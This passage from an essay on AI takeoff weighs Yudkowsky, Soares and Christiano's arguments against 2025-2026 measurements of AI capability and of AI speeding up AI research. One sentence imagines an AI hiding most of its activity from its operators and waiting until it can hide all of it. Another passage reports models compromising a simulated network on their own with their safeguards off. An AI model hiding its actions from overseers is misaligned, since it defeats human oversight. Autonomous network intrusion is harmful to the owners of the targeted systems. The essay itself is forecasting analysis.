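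Christiano also thought Yudkowsky was wrong about what Hanson denied. Hanson accepts that AI will eventually improve itself. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he speculated that within a few years of the first brain emulations, computer copies of human brains, stranger AI systems would be able to double their own productivity in a few weeks. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether other upheavals would come first, and whether a single project could get far ahead of the rest. Soares replied that the order of upheavals matters a great deal in judging who was right, and that events so far had counted against Hanson's view as Soares understood it. AI has advanced a great deal, and brain emulations are still not close. This counts against Hanson's forecast of what would come first, but doesn't affect his argument about culture.

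### Whether recent AI shows thresholds

In 2022, Soares said that he might change his mind if AI passed important capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He admitted that he could only hope to recognise such a threshold when he saw it, and that he had already seen most of the evidence he expected to get in advance. So no measurement can settle the question on his terms, but the record of 2025 and 2026 shows how abruptly AI has been improving.

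The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then it has risen by about 14 points a year. The speedup came from a new training method and didn't involve an AI rewriting itself. But the first of these models scored only about 4 points above the old trend, and the best score then rose at a nearly constant rate for nearly two years.

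In November 2026 the record rose above Epoch's earlier trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The trend had predicted about 168 for the middle of that month, with a 90 percent prediction interval from about 164.5 to 174. The new record was therefore about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the prediction interval. It may be the start of another acceleration, but the gain is far smaller than the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

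*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a much more abrupt result. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber test, is a simulated company network that a model must compromise without human help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth ending early because of an unrelated fault. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

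The network had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore does not show how well the public version would do against a company that defends its network.

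Part of the jump comes from the way the institute scores the test. Suppose a task takes 32 steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of finishing is p³². If p rises from 50 to 90 percent, that chance rises from practically zero to about 3 percent, and most people would see little progress. If p then rises to 99 percent, the chance rises to about 72 percent. In real attempts, a model can recover from some mistakes by going back and trying something else, but giving any long task a single final mark will still tend to hide early progress and exaggerate later progress. Shulman makes this point about long chains of reasoning.

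Other measurements of the same two models show a smaller improvement. The security company Irregular tested both models for OpenAI on 226 separate challenges of varying difficulty and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 161 | 169 |
| Irregular's challenges solved, out of 226 | 34 | 86 |
| Success on Zero Energy | Never | Every completed run |

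GPT-6 Astra's index score was within the range projected from Epoch's trend for that autumn. Its cyber ability grew faster than its general ability, but the older model could already solve 15 percent of Irregular's challenges, and the newer one solved 38 percent. Scores on pass-or-fail tests don't always jump either. On the AI Security Institute's earlier and easier network, one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 attempts out of 10 and a later version in 6, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

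The Zero Energy result reflects more than the scoring method, because an attacker who gets nine tenths of the way into a network has not got in. Success outside the institute's tests is often all-or-nothing too, so smooth progress in ability can have abrupt consequences. This supports Soares's claim that impact has thresholds. It is much weaker support for his claim that many fields will cross them together, because the general index moved by only 8 points while the cyber result went from nothing to complete success.

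Mathematics leaves the question open too. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's 2021 notes, Ngo expected that AI could become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science while still falling well short of general intelligence. Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before any catastrophe, but not with one designing molecular machinery, which he considered a problem of a different order. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, in which AI had a part, therefore fits both views. Software can also check a formal proof with certainty, so success in mathematics does not show that AI has the broader judgement Byrnes has in mind. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced a test built on a complex board game, and the first results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. If that is the missing ability, the jump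 Byrnes describes could still be ahead.

### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to thresholds in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and the online resources that MIRI staff assembled for it. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 1* accompanies the first chapter, "Humanity's Special Power", and covers subjects such as what intelligence is, whether machines can have more of it than people, and whether it has a practical ceiling. The supplement to that chapter says AI will "probably" cross critical thresholds and take off.

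MIRI's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* argues that gradual changes can have abrupt results. Human brains evolved gradually and are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains, but they have much the same parts, with no special module for engineering. Yet only humans have been to the Moon. Self-improvement is one of several examples of how AI could cross a threshold, because feedback loops often create thresholds. AI might also cross one if developers added a missing ability, such as long-term memory, when everything else was already in place.

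MIRI acknowledges that it doesn't know what carried humans over the threshold, so it can't say how near AI is to a similar one. It also accepts much of Ngo's point, agreeing that language and science may not act as thresholds for AIs that have had some knowledge of both from the start. Its suggestion that a model three or four times larger might be enough seems weak given its own figures. By an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size, OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2, which amounts to five fourfold increases. Each model was better than the last, but none gained a lead over its rivals like the one humans have over other apes. A sixth increase might still produce such a lead, but the comparison with brain size gives no particular reason to expect it.

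MIRI treats this question as secondary. It thinks it "decently likely" that an AI will improve itself to superintelligence at unprecedented speed, but says the book's conclusion requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. Thresholds matter mainly as a reason to act early, because the last stretch can go quickly, as when hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to go the rest of the way. The case for danger then depends much less on any theory of takeoff, but more on the argument about alignment. If AI improves slowly, developers can study each system and correct their methods before they build a stronger one. Speed is unimportant to the outcome only if the lessons from weaker systems don't carry over to stronger ones.

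## Gradual acceleration through AI systems that do AI research

Paul Christiano expected developers to have years to learn from weaker systems. In a comment under Soares's June 2022 post, he treated improving AI as one of the many jobs people do. He argued that if AI gradually catches up with people at most jobs, it should overtake them at AI research at roughly the same time. He gave even odds that AI would surpass people at between 15 and 60 percent of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research, though he admitted he had made the figures up.

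AI research involves many tasks, and AI will not take over all of them at once. People will move to the tasks machines still do badly, so each advance will speed up research overall by a limited amount. Christiano therefore expected a fairly smooth acceleration over years rather than decades. The improvements would look like ordinary research and spread between companies in the same way, making it hard for one project to get far ahead of the others.

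He contrasted this with what he took to be MIRI's picture, in which an early AI can improve only some parts of its own design and so soon stops improving. Then a single innovation lets it improve enough of the rest that each gain leads to more, at a time when people still do most research and the world looks much as it does today. Christiano asked why an AI would be so much better at AI research than at everything else. Yudkowsky had once argued that people are poor programmers because their brains have no region specialised for code. Christiano replied that the AI systems that write code have learned to do it much as people do, with the same tools.

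On 19 June Christiano published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. He agreed that most people greatly overestimate how long AI would take to go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it beyond recognition. But he argued that an AI able to double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment research. That speedup would help only if alignment research is about as easy to automate as the research that makes AI more capable.

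### An explosion without a self-improving agent

Gradual automation can still lead to rapid growth. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that Good's intelligence explosion could happen without a machine that redesigns itself. AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as developing training algorithms, building tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of them requires an AI that can do everything. If AI can take over any of these jobs, it can eventually take over all of them. Better AI would then improve AI research, which would produce better AI, without any system modifying itself.

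Drexler thought such research could produce a general-purpose agent that transforms itself, but that this agent would have no natural role in doing the research. Putting the whole research process inside one agent would make the engineering harder with no compensating gain. He also thought the focus on self-improving agents had made people complacent, because they were waiting for an invention that an intelligence explosion does not need.

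By 2026, Drexler looks right that the loop can start without self-modification, but less right about the tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, describes agents that write and run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. These agents are general models that do many kinds of research work, so they are closer to the agents Drexler thought unnecessary than to his collection of specialised services.

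### A simple model of shared work

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff in a long written exchange. One reader complained that Christiano kept describing smooth change and Yudkowsky sudden events, as if a single model could not contain both, and suggested a simple equation:

da/dt = h + ra

Here a is the AI's ability, h is the speed at which people improve it, and ra is the AI's own contribution, which grows with its ability. Suppose h is 1, r is 0.5, a starts at 0 and t is in years. Then a = 2(e^(t/2) − 1). People do all the work at first. After about 1.4 years the AI contributes as much as they do, and progress is twice as fast as people could manage alone. After 2.8 years it is four times as fast, and the AI does three quarters of the work. The pace doubles every 1.4 years throughout, so the curve has no kink where the AI's contribution overtakes people's.

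Christiano had made a similar argument to Yudkowsky in words. He said that when AI takes over its own improvement, it must be working at about the speed of the people it replaces, because a much faster AI would have taken over earlier. But he found the equation too simple and expected growth to speed up more than it allows. He thought AI's efficiency would double about once a year with people alone doing the work, every six months once AI did most of it, and faster still after that, although the time each round takes, which Ord had pointed out, would eventually limit this.

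A gain in generality could make AI suddenly better at research. Suppose r jumps from 0.5 to 2 just as the two contributions become equal.

| | r stays at 0.5 | r jumps to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement just afterwards | 2 | 5 |
| Time for the pace to double | 1.4 years | 4 months |
| Ability one year later | 4.6 | 18 |

The curve now has a kink, which the loop amplifies. If the AI's contribution had risen from 1 to 4 and stayed there, ability would have reached only 7 a year later. These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Soares's thresholds and Christiano's shared work can fit in the same equation, and the two men disagree mainly about whether r can jump.

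### Whether the AI's contribution could jump

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly weaker AI will come before any very powerful one, but he denied that its effect must be only slightly weaker. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of what makes a human brain work, but nowhere near 10 percent of the human effect on the world. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes well enough to start replacing other methods, but the first AlphaFold did not. An AI that could hide 95 percent of its activity from its operators would have reason to wait, while one that could hide all of it might act.

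Another reader compared Yudkowsky's view of general intelligence to a steam locomotive with a part missing. It moves only as fast as people can push it until someone fits the part. Then it accelerates to full speed, without ever running steadily at a fifth of that speed. Someone else objected that real steam engines began as weak, wasteful pumps and needed many improvements before they could move their own weight. That history supports Christiano's view, because engineers will use bad engines while they work on better ones. Another reply was that a prototype's effect depends on the technology, since one of the first nuclear bombs destroyed Hiroshima even though those bombs were crude by later standards.

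Under Soares's post, a commenter argued that the average error of language models falls smoothly while particular skills appear abruptly. The commenter suggested that an AI that suddenly became able to combine ideas from neuroscience, chip design and the theory of neural networks might make AI a hundred times more efficient. Christiano answered that AI would speed up such work slightly before speeding it up radically. He expected important innovations to cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of two or perhaps ten.

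Much of the smooth progress Christiano predicts comes from averaging over thousands of skills, each of which improves in jumps at different times. But as one of the 2021 commenters noted, designing better AIs may be a fairly narrow task, so AI's ability to do it may improve much more unevenly than the economy. This seems the best reason to doubt that r will rise smoothly, and only measurement can show whether it does.

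### How far AI speeds up AI research in 2026

An AI that writes most of a laboratory's code may speed up its research much less than its coding. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 55 percent as long as before, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast.

Clark and Favaro reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. Long Yue (2026), who covered the essay for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026. The company's figure for research as a whole is much lower. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

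Thomas Kwa of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tried to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become from the growth in their code. The discussion of his post shows why this is hard. If coding is half the work, and research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding can only double the useful code. An eightfold rise would then mean that engineers were writing a lot of code they would once have considered not worth writing. Another commenter described testing more product ideas with AI but finding good ones about as often as before.

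**Individual tasks.** Long Yue also reports an internal survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. Such surveys are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier survey because of its sample size and framing, and because people have difficulty judging their own speedup. Timed trials avoid that difficulty, and METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed software developers down while newer ones speed them up. By its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), however, METR no longer considered its trial method reliable.

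The best measurement of the overall pace of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

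Anthropic's version of the Epoch index gave a speedup of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9. Across all developers, the speedup was only 1.4. METR suggested that the older Anthropic scores might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right and the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

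Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic was also more cautious in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that it had already passed that factor, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

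A doubling over about a year, with people and AI sharing the work, is much closer to Christiano's picture than to a seed AI developed in a basement. A later jump is still possible, because the curve in the simple model is just as smooth until r changes.

### The forecasts of 2022

Christiano gave Soares a testable forecast. He expected that by the time AI was doubling the pace of AI research, similar systems would be creating at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year outside AI research. His median guess was about $1 trillion. He also expected standard benchmarks, the method METR used, to remain a meaningful way to measure the pace of research.

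Revenue gives a rough check. Long Yue reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and was expected to reach $50 billion by the end of June 2026. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Revenue can understate the value produced, because customers usually gain more than they pay and, Todd argues, competition from open-source models tends to hold prices below value. Revenue can also overstate value, because some customers pay for experiments that produce nothing useful.

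Hundreds of billions of dollars in value across the whole industry therefore seems plausible. Reaching $1 trillion, twenty times Anthropic's expected revenue, would take very large gains to customers or very large sales by other companies. If Anthropic's doubling is the right test, Christiano's lower figure looks about right and his median may be too high. If he meant the whole field, where METR's estimate is 1.4, it is too early to judge. The forecast describes something Yudkowsky had not expected to matter much. He told Christiano in 2021 that regulation and slow institutions could keep even impressive AI from showing up in economic growth until the world ended abruptly.

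In the same comments, Soares doubted that language models could get to fully automated programming or engineering. He said he would be surprised if tools like Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, smoothly improved until they could do "fully-automated programming of complex projects like twitter". He conceded that he was losing a few Bayes points to Christiano every day, because Christiano predicted each small step while Soares thought the models might hit a wall at any time.

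They have not hit one. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's estimates of the longest programming tasks that successive models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human programmer.

| Model | Length of task |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

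Task length grew more than a thousandfold in a little over three years, and no single model accounts for most of that growth. Soares had said such smooth improvement would surprise him, though it has not yet reached the end point he named. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed one human intervention, which the researchers considered avoidable, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. Building and running something like Twitter is a far larger job. Still, progress since 2022 has been closer to the steady improvement Christiano expected than to the wall Soares suspected.

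### Tasks with and without a clear answer

Nearly all of this progress is on tasks where a computer can check the result. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence will follow. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effect on society more than AI's abilities do.

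Their evidence comes from CRUX, their project for testing AI on long, messy tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two good unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both. Two cases make a small sample, and the graders may have favoured the approaches they had taken themselves. But the study tests the part of research that benchmarks leave out, and the agents clearly failed at it.

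If the gap persists and people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers, they will increasingly hold up AI's faster engineering, which limits the loop. The simple model leaves out this limit because it adds the contributions of people and AI together, so AI could carry on alone. METR's estimate of a doubling covers well-specified tasks, so it may overstate how much faster the rest of research is moving.

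The gap also counts against a simple version of Soares's claim about generality, since these agents were excellent at engineering but poor at research. Soares could answer that they have not crossed his threshold, and that training against automatic checks teaches something shallower than the general ability he meant. That may be true, but the answer is open to Christiano's 2022 complaint that nothing seemed to contradict Soares's model "until the end of days".

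Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the CRUX test on new models, which could help. If agents get a little further with each generation, open-ended research is probably one more set of skills that AI learns gradually. Going from failure to success in several unrelated fields at once would look much more like Soares's threshold. Graders would need to score partial progress, for the same reason as in the pass-or-fail cyber tests.

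Alignment research has few automatic checks, and much of the work is deciding what to test and whether to trust a reassuring result. If AI speeds up checkable work first, it will make models more capable before it helps people align them, and the years of gradual acceleration will give less protection than Christiano expected.
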